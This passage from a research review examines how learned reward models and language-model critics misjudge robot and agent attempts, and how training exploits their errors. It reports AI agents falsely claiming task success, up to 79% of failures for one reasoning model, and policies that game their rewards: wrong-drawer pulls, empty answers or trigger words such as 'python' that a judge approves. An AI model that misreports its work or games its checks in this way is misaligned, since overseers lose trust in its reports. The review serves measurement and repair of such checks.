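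|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each rate comes from 20 trials. In simulation, too, the more accurate reward models produced the more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on recorded videos is a useful guide to how well a robot will learn from it. However, their comparison measures how often the policies succeed and does not show what they do when they fail.

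Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, found a problem of that second kind in RoboReward. They trained a policy to pick up objects, using the smaller RoboReward model both as the reward and as the signal to end an attempt. The model often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, so the attempt ended early and the policy learned from a false success. This happened even though RoboReward's training data had included mismatched instructions and its scoring guide listed handling the wrong object as an example of no success.

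Liang and colleagues trained their own model, Robometer, on over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, including many failures that nobody had scored. Scoring a failed attempt frame by frame is hard, but judging a success better than a failure is easy. They therefore trained Robometer partly on pairs of videos, asking it to pick the one that better fitted the instruction. Some pairs set a success against a failure, others included a video of a different task, and others included a video that ran partly backwards, as if the robot had undone its work. Given a single video, Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame.

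On the picking task, training with Robometer raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, where the detector also decided when the first stage was complete, the rates were 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. A detector's mistakes can do more harm when commands are chained, because a false success starts the next command before the previous one has been completed.

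Robometer's judgments also seemed to depend on the instruction. Given one video of the requested task and one of a different task, it ranked the right one higher 97.6% of the time. Liang and colleagues warn, however, that it may miss failures unlike those in its training data and that it has no direct information about contact forces or grip firmness.

### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

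A harder test is an attempt that performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The simulator recorded every drawer's position, so they could count successes, wrong-object failures (the robot pulled the upper drawer further open instead) and all other failures. The reward models saw only camera images.

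Luo and colleagues trained copies of the policy on different rewards and tested each copy on the same 512 starting situations. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and 14.1% ended in a wrong-object failure. "Robometer with its published procedure" means the training method its creators recommend, which rewards progress, penalizes every step, and ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6.

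| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published procedure | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The increase of 1.6 points under the true reward is within the margin of error. All the learned rewards improved the policy at its task but also taught it to open the wrong drawer more often. The success rate rose from 17% to 27% under Robometer, so someone who watched only that number would have concluded that training was going well.

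The same thing happened on a physical robot arm, in 120 trials for each kind of policy. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer, but only to 10.0% for those trained on true completion. Success rose to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion.

A standard check of the reward model would not have raised an alarm either. The usual measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the policy's attempts before training, Robometer reached a respectable 0.85. Between successes and wrong-object failures alone, it reached only 0.54. The overall figure is an average of the comparisons with each kind of failure, weighted by how common that kind is:

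0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

About 83% of the failures were of the other kind, mostly attempts in which the robot made no progress. Robometer detected these easily, which made its weakness on the rest hard to see. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one, because it had identified the task as opening a drawer but not which drawer to open.

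The success test in the published procedure performs even worse here. In a related set of runs on the drawer task, it approved 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. By the odds rule for gates, using such a test to admit skills to a library would multiply the odds of a success against a wrong-object failure by 0.73/0.89, or 0.82. If these rates also hold for the policy before training, the test would approve about as many wrong-object failures as successes (each 12.5% of all attempts), although the policy succeeds more often than it opens the wrong drawer. After training on Robometer, approved wrong-object failures would slightly outnumber approved successes.

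### Why training amplified a failure that scored no higher than success

Robometer gave the policy's initial successes a mean score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. It may seem odd that training should increase the outcome with the lower score. Luo and colleagues explain it with a standard result about training that rewards a high score but charges the policy for drifting away from its starting behaviour. If r(τ) is the score of an attempt τ, π₀(τ) its probability before training, and β the price of drifting, the best policy produces the attempt with probability proportional to

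π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β).

Any kind of attempt that scores above the average of all attempts therefore becomes more common, at least while training is gentle, even if it scores lower than successes do. The average score was only 0.32 because most attempts failed without making progress. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above that, so both became more common as other failures became rarer. In a second version of the experiment, which started from a different policy, training turned 302 of these other failures into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures.

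The formula also roughly predicts the size of the changes. At the start of training, each kind of attempt grows in proportion to its initial frequency times its lead over the average score. This is 0.172 × 0.32, or 0.055, for successes and 0.141 × 0.29, or 0.041, for wrong-object failures, so wrong-object failures should initially grow about three-quarters as fast as successes. Over the whole of training they grew slightly more. The formula only reweights existing behaviour and doesn't account for the new behaviour that real training creates.

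With stronger training, the highest scores matter more than the averages. If a type of failure gets the highest scores, the policy shifts towards it even from successful behaviour, and the success rate falls. Luo and colleagues saw this in some runs of a simpler set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random input to the policy. A falling success rate is the familiar sign of an exploited reward, and it is much easier to notice than what happened in the main experiment.

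Luo and colleagues tested the explanation by making predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it was mostly in place of stacking the correct cube. The prediction depended on which of these two outcomes Robometer scored higher. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, so they predicted trouble in the one arrangement of three where this favoured the decoy. In that arrangement, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it eliminated them and raised success to 84% and 88%.

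This may be why Liang and colleagues got better results. They report that, on their own task, training with Robometer taught the policy to avoid moving the wrong object. The same reward model can reinforce or remove a mistake, depending on the scene and on what the policy already does.

### Checking and repairing a learned reward

The explanation suggests a check that needs relatively few attempts. The designer runs the untrained policy, labels each attempt by outcome, and scores all the attempts with the reward model. The designer then compares the mean score of each known kind of failure with the mean score of the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts for the check, compared with 5,040 in one training run. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they had made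 seven of the nine predictions before training.

The check covers only failures that the designer thought to label and that the untrained policy already produces. With the 2019 classifiers, training led the policy to states that nobody had seen before. A check of initial behaviour can't find those states, so it complements a method such as VICE, which reacts to new states as they appear.

Gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures, but two changes to the reward helped. In one, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. The classifier gave wrong-object failures below-average scores, and using it as the reward raised the success rate without increasing those failures. This method is similar to the older practice of building a classifier for each task, and it requires the same labelling.

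The other fix needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction does not mention to its starting position, re-renders the scene, and passes the new images to the same Robometer model. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have changed nothing. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, nearly the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared.

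A simpler rule, which cancels the reward whenever an unmentioned object moves, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. The redrawing method requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so a robot that learns only in the real world could not use it. Policies trained with this method in simulation transferred to the physical arm, where 18.3% of trials succeeded and 10.8% ended in a wrong-object failure.

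The experiments cover two tasks and one type of failure, so they do not show how common the problem is. But they show that training can steadily strengthen a failure even while the success rate rises and overall accuracy is good.

### Noisy checkers in language-model training

Language models that learn mathematics or programming often train on a similar reward, from a program that compares the model's answer with a known one or runs its code on tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checkers, including checkers that are themselves language models, and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

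Random errors are the milder kind. Suppose a checker wrongly approves a share ρ⁺ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones. If the errors depend on nothing else, they shrink the learning signal by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

Learning slows as J falls, stops at J = 0, and goes in the wrong direction when J is negative. In one study, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The language model still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% under correct rewards. The tolerance varies, however, and a different model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30%.

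The formula treats false positives and false negatives alike, which seems to contradict the robot-arm experiment by Lin and colleagues, where false positives did more harm. False positives were also more harmful on programming tasks, but only slightly. At the same J of 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, against 20.8 with clean rewards.

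The difference is much larger when an error is systematic, meaning that it depends on some feature of the answer. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems, the checker approved any answer that contained a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because using it brought too little reward compared with answering correctly.

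The damage varied with the product of how far the trigger's reward exceeded the average and how often the model produced the trigger before training. Luo and colleagues' formula for the drawer task contains the same product. Opening the wrong drawer was an effective trigger because the untrained policy already did it in one attempt in seven, and because it received nearly as much reward as success.

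A systematic false positive is dangerous only if the policy can reach the behavior that triggers it, which sometimes depends on luck. Five of ten training runs with the same language-model judge collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to give empty answers, which the judge approved. In another study, weak tests for programming problems passed some incorrect programs, but the share of these false passes did not grow over 800 training steps. They inflated the model's reward by about 8 points and had almost no effect on its accuracy on new problems.

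Repairs for language models resemble those for robots and have similar limits. One team collected strings that fooled a judge and retrained the judge on them, much as VICE uses a policy's exploits as examples of failure. The average number of false approvals in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and collapses caused by false approvals stopped. But a new search still found strings that the retrained judges approved between 9% and 31% of the time. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers periodically used a perfectly reliable checker, much as the robot asked a person. Using it every ten steps was enough for a stalled model to start learning again. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

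Almost all of these studies concern single answers to mathematics or programming problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that act over many steps. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

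## How often language-model critics approve failures

Most agents that build skill libraries don't train against their critic, so the critic's initial error rate matters a lot. Researchers measure it by comparing the critic's verdicts with a reference check, such as a program that inspects the result or a person who reviews the attempt. The false-approval rate (f in the formula for an imperfect gate) is the share of failures that the critic approves, and the false-rejection rate (1 − t) is the share of successes that it rejects.

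### Blocksworld and its follow-up

The early measurements used puzzles because a short program can check any answer. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write a plan for each of 100 Blocksworld problems and used a second call to GPT-4 as the critic. If the critic rejected a plan, GPT-4 used its comments to try again, for up to 15 rounds. VAL, a program that checks plans move by move, then graded the final plan from each run.

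The critic approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans (84%) and rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones (2%). GPT-4 solved 40 problems with its first plan and 55 with the critic's help. With VAL in place of the critic, it solved 88.

The 84% overstates how often the critic would approve a bad plan on first reading. A run continued only after a rejection, so the figure leaves out bad plans that the critic rejected earlier in the run. Runs averaged 3.48 plans, which means the critic must have rejected about 248 earlier ones. If all of those were invalid, it approved 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%, and if some were valid, the rate was higher. The final approvals still determine what enters a skill library, and one that stored every approved plan would have held 92 plans, 38 of them faulty.

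*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the work to other puzzles, again with GPT-4 in both roles. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the actions renamed to unrelated words such as "succumb". The last column of the table shows the result of applying the odds rule for gates to the paper's counts.

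| Puzzle | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Factor by which approval changes the odds that an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10%) | 213 of 1,029 (21%) | 7.6 |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (7%) | 113 of 118 (96%) | 0.65 |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) | 4.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) | 5.8 |

The Blocksworld critic now looks much like the invented gate that passed 90% of sound candidates and 20% of unsound ones. On graph colouring, the critic rejected nearly everything, and the few answers it approved were less likely to be right than the rest. (The factor for Mystery Blocksworld rests on only five approvals.)

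These different patterns had different effects on the full loop, which Stechly and colleagues ran on 100 problems per puzzle.

| Puzzle | First answer only | GPT-4 as critic | Sound checker that says only "wrong" | Sound checker, same question asked up to 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
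| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

On three of the four puzzles, GPT-4 did worse with its own critic than with no critic. It often solved a graph-colouring problem on the first try, but the critic rejected the answer and GPT-4 ran out of rounds on worse ones. A sound checker helped on every puzzle. In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback and did not see its earlier attempts, yet it kept most of the gain, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from repeated guessing and a reliable check. The critic's comments were of little use, and on graph colouring they cited links that did not exist.

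GPT-4 is several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. But any critic can have a low false-approval rate simply because it rejects everything, including successes.

### Why accuracy misleads

On graph colouring, 72.4% of the critic's verdicts were correct. Rejecting every answer would have been correct 76.4% of the time, because 382 of the 500 answers were wrong. Accuracy weights the rates of false approval and false rejection by how common failures and successes are in the test set.

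A 2026 experiment on customer-service agents, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* by Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, has the same problem on a smaller scale. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to shops and airlines and a program compares the final database with the correct one. Quinn and colleagues use "over-crediting" to mean approving a fluent but failed attempt. Their critic read a transcript of the attempt, including the results of the agent's commands, and applied a rubric, a written list of criteria.

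One version of the critic used a generic rubric. A second used criteria that a language model had rewritten after reading training attempts the critic had misjudged, along with their true outcomes. A third used the generic rubric plus four labelled examples. All three were tested on the same 62 attempts.

| Critic | Failures approved | Successes rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 of 52 (17%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 73% |
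| Tuned rubric | 6 of 52 (12%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 77% |
| Generic rubric with four examples | 17 of 52 (33%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 61% |
| Reject everything | 0 of 52 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 84% |

The generic critic approved 20% of successful attempts and 17% of failed ones, so it was barely better than chance at telling them apart. Only 2 of the 11 attempts it approved had succeeded. A rule that rejects every attempt has the highest accuracy, but it would leave a skill library empty.

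Tuning the rubric cut the number of over-credited attempts from 9 to 6, which is a third, not the rough half that Quinn and colleagues report. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three attempts, and all three favoured the tuned rubric. If the rubrics were equally good, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time by chance. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the critic approved 23 of 47 failures with the generic rubric and 22 with the tuned one.

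The approval rate for failures also varied widely by kind of task. With the generic rubric, the critic approved 2 of 36 failed retail attempts but 7 of 16 failed airline attempts. An agent collecting skills for airline bookings would therefore have far more of its failures approved than the overall rate of 17% suggests. These results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, acting as both agent and critic, so stronger critics may do considerably better.

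### Tests that the critic writes itself

A critic can also write tests and let a program run them, as in *OpenSkill*. A separate language-model session reads the task and the agent's output files, searches public documents for facts to test against, and writes up to 60 checks. The candidate skill passes if the output satisfies all of them. If not, the agent revises the skill, up to three times.

The agent had failed 43 and completed 41 of the 84 tasks used to compare these substitute tests with the true ones. The substitute tests approved 25 of the 43 failures (58%) and rejected 8 of the 41 successes (20%). Real successes made up 49% of all the attempts and only 57% of the approved ones.

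The 25 false approvals were of three kinds:

- **Near misses (12 tasks).** The output passed 81% of the true tests on average, but the benchmark gives no credit unless every test passes. The substitute tests had missed a few unusual cases.
- **Partly correct work (11 tasks).** The output passed about half of the true tests. In some cases it had the right format and wrong contents, such as a well-formed data file with incorrect numbers.
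- **Completely wrong work (2 tasks).** One task involved searching for similar chemicals and the other translating code. The model did not know enough about either to write a meaningful test.

A near miss can still cause trouble if a later program calls the skill on the case that fails. The 11 partly correct outputs are harder to excuse, because they show that the tests cover what is easy to check.

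In a sample of 15 tasks, a language model judged that the substitute tests covered 120 of the 135 purposes of the true tests, or 89%. Coverage this high is compatible with approving more than half of the failures, because one gap is enough to let a failure through and a task in the sample had nine purposes on average. If each purpose is covered with probability 0.89, independently of the others, all nine are covered only about 35% of the time.

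Three of the eight false rejections came from checks that were too strict. The other five happened because the system for writing or running tests broke down, mostly on unusual tasks such as fixing a build system.

### Critics of web and computer-use agents

Agents that click through websites and desktop programs produce long sequences of screenshots, and simple programs can't grade most of their tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three critics' judgments with human labels on attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators hired through Browserbase labelled another 106.

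The critic from the WebVoyager benchmark uses the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge uses the list of actions and a few screenshots it selects as relevant, but not the final answer. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier writes its criteria before seeing the attempt, picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and makes an extra pass to check for unwanted side effects, such as buying an item the user didn't ask for.

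| Critic and underlying model | Failures approved (in-house set) | Successes rejected (in-house set) | Failures approved (Browserbase set) | Successes rejected (Browserbase set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

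The accuracy figures published with these rates imply that the in-house set had about 60 failures and 80 successes, and the Browserbase set about 89 failures and 17 successes. A rate based on only 17 successes is imprecise, because each one changes it by about six percentage points.

Replacing the older model with GPT-5.2 made both existing critics approve fewer failures, but they also rejected more successes in every comparison, so part of the improvement came from greater strictness. With the same model, the Universal Verifier approved fewer failures than either critic on both sets. Its 1% rate on the in-house set is probably too low, because Rosset and colleagues used that set to develop it. The 8% rate on the Browserbase set is a fairer estimate.

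Those two rates would produce very different skill libraries. Nearly everything the Universal Verifier approved in the in-house set was a real success, but only about six in ten of its approvals were correct in the Browserbase set, where far fewer attempts succeeded.

Other recent measurements also show critics that tend to reject attempts. AgentRewardBench is a 2025 collection of web-agent attempts with expert labels. Rosset and colleagues report that its creators found no critic whose approvals were right more than 70% of the time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer critics on 292 AgentRewardBench attempts, 32% of which were successful. For critics that generate text, 77% to 89% of approvals were right, but they rejected 35% to 65% of the successes. These figures imply that they approved 2% to 9% of the roughly 199 failures. Kev-4B, a small model built to make decisions quickly,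 rejected only 12% of the successes but approved about 22% of the failures.

None of the critics detected side effects well. A workflow stored in a skill library repeats its side effects every time an agent uses it.

The human labels have errors too. When Rosset and colleagues showed the Browserbase annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes, or the reasoning may have swayed them. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of phone-agent attempts before discussing their disagreements. If a critic's measured error rate is only a few percent, the human labels may be too inaccurate to show any further improvement.

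### Evidence that the critic never sees

When capable models approve failed work, the evidence needed to judge it is often missing from their input. An edited document can look perfect on screen even though the agent never saved it. *OpenComputer* (2026), a project that builds software environments for such agents, notes that many conditions for success are recorded in an application's internal state and do not show in screenshots.

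Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, tested how much a critic benefits from better access to the machine. They compared a critic that reads screenshots in a single pass with VeriCUA, which inspects the machine after the agent has finished and can open files, query databases and take new screenshots. VeriCUA checks the agent's own statements and never accepts them as sufficient proof, and it can decline to give a verdict. Both critics used the same Gemini model, and each benchmark's own program supplied the reference check.

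| Environment | Screenshot critic: failures approved | Screenshot critic: successes rejected | VeriCUA: failures approved | VeriCUA: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 30.3% | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 25.0% | 13.9% | 28.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 40.0% | 5.4% | 40.0% |

VeriCUA at least halved false approvals on every benchmark. It rejected more successes only on OSWorld, where the increase was small, even though the table counts its undecided cases as rejections. The model stayed the same in this comparison, so the gain came from how the critic gathered and weighed evidence.

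The screenshot critic is another example of accuracy being a poor guide to how often approvals are wrong. It was 73% accurate on OSWorld and 72% on ScienceBoard, but 32% of its approvals were wrong on OSWorld and 57% on ScienceBoard.

Access to the machine did not help a third critic, which wrote checking programs without first exploring the application. These programs sometimes checked the wrong place. In the three environments, the critic approved 16.9%, 25.9% and 21.7% of failures and rejected 15.2%, 21.9% and 27.5% of successes.

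A critic that checks only the outcome of an attempt can also miss faults in the steps that led to it. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), such a critic missed 66% of the runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool and wrongly flagged 33% of the clean runs, so it would have approved faulty and clean runs about equally often. A critic that examined each step, using a 14-billion-parameter model, caught all of these faults with no false alarms. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the step-by-step critic flagged every run, clean or faulty.

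### Trust in the agent's account

A critic sometimes accepts what the agent says despite having evidence that the task failed. This happened in all three τ-bench attempts on which Quinn and colleagues' rubrics disagreed. In one, the booking system replied that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. In another, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading some flights but never made the change. In the third, the agent promised a certificate without verifying the order. The generic critic approved all three with scores between 0.85 and 0.90.

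The tuned rubric required signs that the agent had carried out the request. When Quinn and colleagues removed that criterion, false approvals rose from 6 to 7 of the 52 failures. A difference of one attempt is weak evidence that any single criterion matters, but the three transcripts show the mechanism fairly clearly.

Agents often report success when they have failed, so a critic that relies on their reports will often be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 attempts on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Agents claimed success in 3% of their failures on telephone-support tasks and in 45% to 48% of their failures in domains where the agent could act on the system but the customer could not. The highest rate, 79%, came from a model that reasons at length before answering. It often reasoned that the task was complete instead of checking the database.

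VeriCUA's rule that an agent's claim is not evidence appears to help. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false completion reports, and it rejected more of them than either of the other two methods in all three environments. Rosset and colleagues likewise instruct their verifier to prefer screenshots to the agent's statements. They also found that a critic that writes its criteria while looking at an attempt tends to base them on what the agent did instead of what the user asked for.

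### Mistaken beliefs that agent and critic share

A critic may accept an error because it would have made the same one. If the agent mistakes a function's output in feet for metres, a critic built on the same model may make the same mistake. OpenSkill's test writer does not see the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning cannot mislead it, but it can still share the agent's gaps in knowledge. The chemical-search task may be an example of a shared gap, since its critic lacked the knowledge to test the answer.

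It is hard to say how much of the error rate comes from beliefs the critic shares with the agent. GPT-4 judged GPT-4 in the Blocksworld studies, Qwen judged Qwen on τ-bench, and Gemini judged Gemini in VeriCUA's online tests, but a critic from the same family could also do badly because it is not good at the task. The WebVoyager critic used GPT-4o to judge a different model, Fara-7B, and still approved 45% to 60% of failures. An experiment to isolate the effect of shared beliefs would have to compare equally able critics that differ only in whether they share a model with the agent.

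Whatever the share, using a different model is a weaker remedy than reading a database, since the errors of different models also overlap.

### Trained classifiers and critics compared

The robot policies were trained against their detectors. In most of the critic measurements, by contrast, a fixed language model attempted a task a few times and the critic judged the result.

| | Trained classifier that rewards a robot | Language-model critic that guards a skill library |
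|---|---|---|
| **What it observes** | Camera images, usually from one or a few viewpoints | Text or screenshots, and in some systems files, databases or test results |
| **How errors arise** | The robot reaches scenes unlike the labelled examples, or the classifier ignores a detail such as which drawer opened | Evidence is missing, the critic trusts the agent's account, or the model lacks the knowledge to notice the error |
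| **How hard the agent is optimised against it** | Training adjusts the policy over hours of practice or thousands of attempts | The agent retries a few times per task, and its weights stay the same |
| **Whether it is updated** | The simplest method keeps it fixed; VICE retrains it during practice | It usually stays fixed while the agent works, though designers may rewrite its prompt or rubric |
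| **Whether its false positives are within reach** | Often, because practice explores many states and training strengthens whatever scores well | Common ones are, because the agent's ordinary failures already include them; rare ones are harder to reach by retrying alone |

A trained classifier is sometimes more accurate than a language-model critic. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes simple classifiers that look only at which words appear in a transcript and how often. For the same amount of human review, they found 4 to 8 times as many false claims of success as the best language-model critic. However, the researchers fitted these classifiers to finished transcripts, so no agent had adapted to them. An agent trained against them could probably learn to avoid their warnings by changing its wording.

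The amount of optimisation matters more than the type of detector. If an agent has probability p of producing a certain deceptive result on each independent attempt, the chance that the result appears at least once in n attempts is at most n × p. If it occurs once in a thousand attempts, it will be the outcome of four attempts at most 0.4% of the time, even if the critic always approves it. Training has no such limit because each update can raise p, as happened with the language model that learned to give its judge empty answers.

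Retrying has a stronger effect when the critic gives advice, as Voyager's does, because each attempt then depends on the feedback from the one before. With a skill library, a trick that the critic approved once may also appear in the prompt for a later task, making the agent more likely to use it again even if the model's weights are frozen. In principle, the agent could exploit its critic this way for a long time.

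None of these critic studies shows that. The closest is an experiment with OpenSkill on SocialMaze, a set of social-reasoning tasks. The agent scored 82.7% with a limit of three rounds of revision, 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. With a limit of five or ten, it did worse than an agent with no skills, which scored 81.6%. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting, meaning the revisions increasingly suited the substitute tests instead of the real tasks.

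Overfitting of this kind would be a mild form of exploitation, but a falling score alone does not establish it. GPT-4's results on graph colouring also fell over more rounds with its own critic, because the critic rejected correct answers and GPT-4 replaced them with worse ones. OpenSkill's tests also rejected some successes, and the system keeps the last version of a skill, not the best one. To demonstrate sustained exploitation, an experiment would have to show that the critic's approval rises or holds steady while true success falls, and that the agent reuses the same trick on new tasks.

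## Experiments that replace or corrupt the gate

To measure how much worse an agent becomes when a critic decides which skills to keep, researchers have to hold the agent fixed and change only the gate, because the critic's error rate on recorded attempts doesn't show the effect on the agent. They can replace a reliable check with a critic or a coin toss, or deliberately corrupt the reliable check's verdicts. Several teams did this in 2026, and most found smaller losses than a calculation based on false admissions would suggest, partly because of how they designed their experiments.

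### Grading an answer by solving the task

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models a critic that has no answer key as a teacher marking a multiple-choice test without the key. The critic works out its own answer to each question and approves the agent's answer if the two match.

The model needs two quantities: k, the number of possible answers, and c, the critic's competence, which is the probability that its own answer is right. It assumes that the critic reaches its answer independently of the agent, and that its mistakes fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong answers. Both pass rates in the formula for an imperfect gate then follow:

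- The critic approves a right answer whenever it finds the right answer itself, so t = c.
- The critic approves a wrong answer only if it makes a mistake and lands on the same wrong answer, so f = (1 − c)/(k − 1).

AUC is the measure that the robot researchers called AUROC. With ties counting as half, it equals (1 + t − f)/2 for a critic that only approves or rejects. Substituting the two rates gives

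AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

The critic beats chance only if c is above 1/k, the success rate of guessing. The odds rule gives the same threshold, because an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f = c(k − 1)/(1 − c). With four options, approval from a critic that can solve half the questions triples the odds, and approval from one that can solve 90% multiplies them by 27.

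When answers are free text, k has no practical limit and two independent mistakes almost never coincide, so the model predicts that the critic approves no wrong answers. Real critics do approve some, and the model is probably wrong because it assumes independence. If agent and critic tend to make the same mistakes, f is larger than the formula predicts. AUC still equals (1 + c − f)/2, so a critic that endorses wrong answers as often as it finds right ones is useless, however competent it is. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their formula as an upper limit, and competence above 1/k as necessary but not sufficient.

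The model covers only tasks with a single right answer, graded without a rubric or outside evidence. It does not cover Voyager's critic, which reads the character's inventory and so can confirm that the character has a pickaxe without being able to work out how to craft one.

### How close real critics came to the limit

To test the limit, Chen and colleagues used SkillOpt, a program that repeatedly revises a page of guidance for an agent whose model stays fixed. SkillOpt keeps a revision only if it raises the agent's score on held-out questions. The gate controls one document rather than a whole library, but it makes the same kind of decision. The agent was Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and the main critic was the larger Claude Sonnet. In this first stage, SkillOpt used the answer key for every decision and only logged the critic's scores, so the critic could not influence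 the answers it graded.

The mathematics questions were at research level and had five options each. Sonnet solved 26.7% of them on its own, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing. Its pass rates under the model are t = 0.267 and f = 0.733/4 = 0.183, which limit the AUC to (1 + 0.267 − 0.183)/2 = 0.542. Even at that limit, an approval would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 1.46. The observed AUC was 0.489, slightly worse than chance. Sonnet would score that low if it endorsed 29% of wrong answers instead of 18%. Random noise in its scores could also lower the AUC to 0.5, with sampling error accounting for the remaining difference.

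The figure of 0.489 compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Comparing answers across questions can make a critic look better than it is, because easy questions tend to get both right answers and high scores. A critic could score above 0.5 on that comparison without reading the answers, by judging how hard each question looked. On factual questions, Sonnet's AUC was 0.855 across questions but 0.735 between answers to the same question.

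| Task | Critic | Competence | Upper limit on AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| GPQA science questions, 4 options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (across questions) |
| GPQA science questions, 4 options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (across questions) |

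Haiku exceeded the limit on GPQA, where the agent had answered each question only once and no comparison within questions was possible. The difficulty of the questions may have inflated the result. Haiku may also grade better than it solves, because the agent's reasoning gives it something to check. In that case its competence while grading would have to be about 0.69. (Chen and colleagues suggest that 0.66 would be enough, but their formula then gives a limit of 0.773, which is still too low.)

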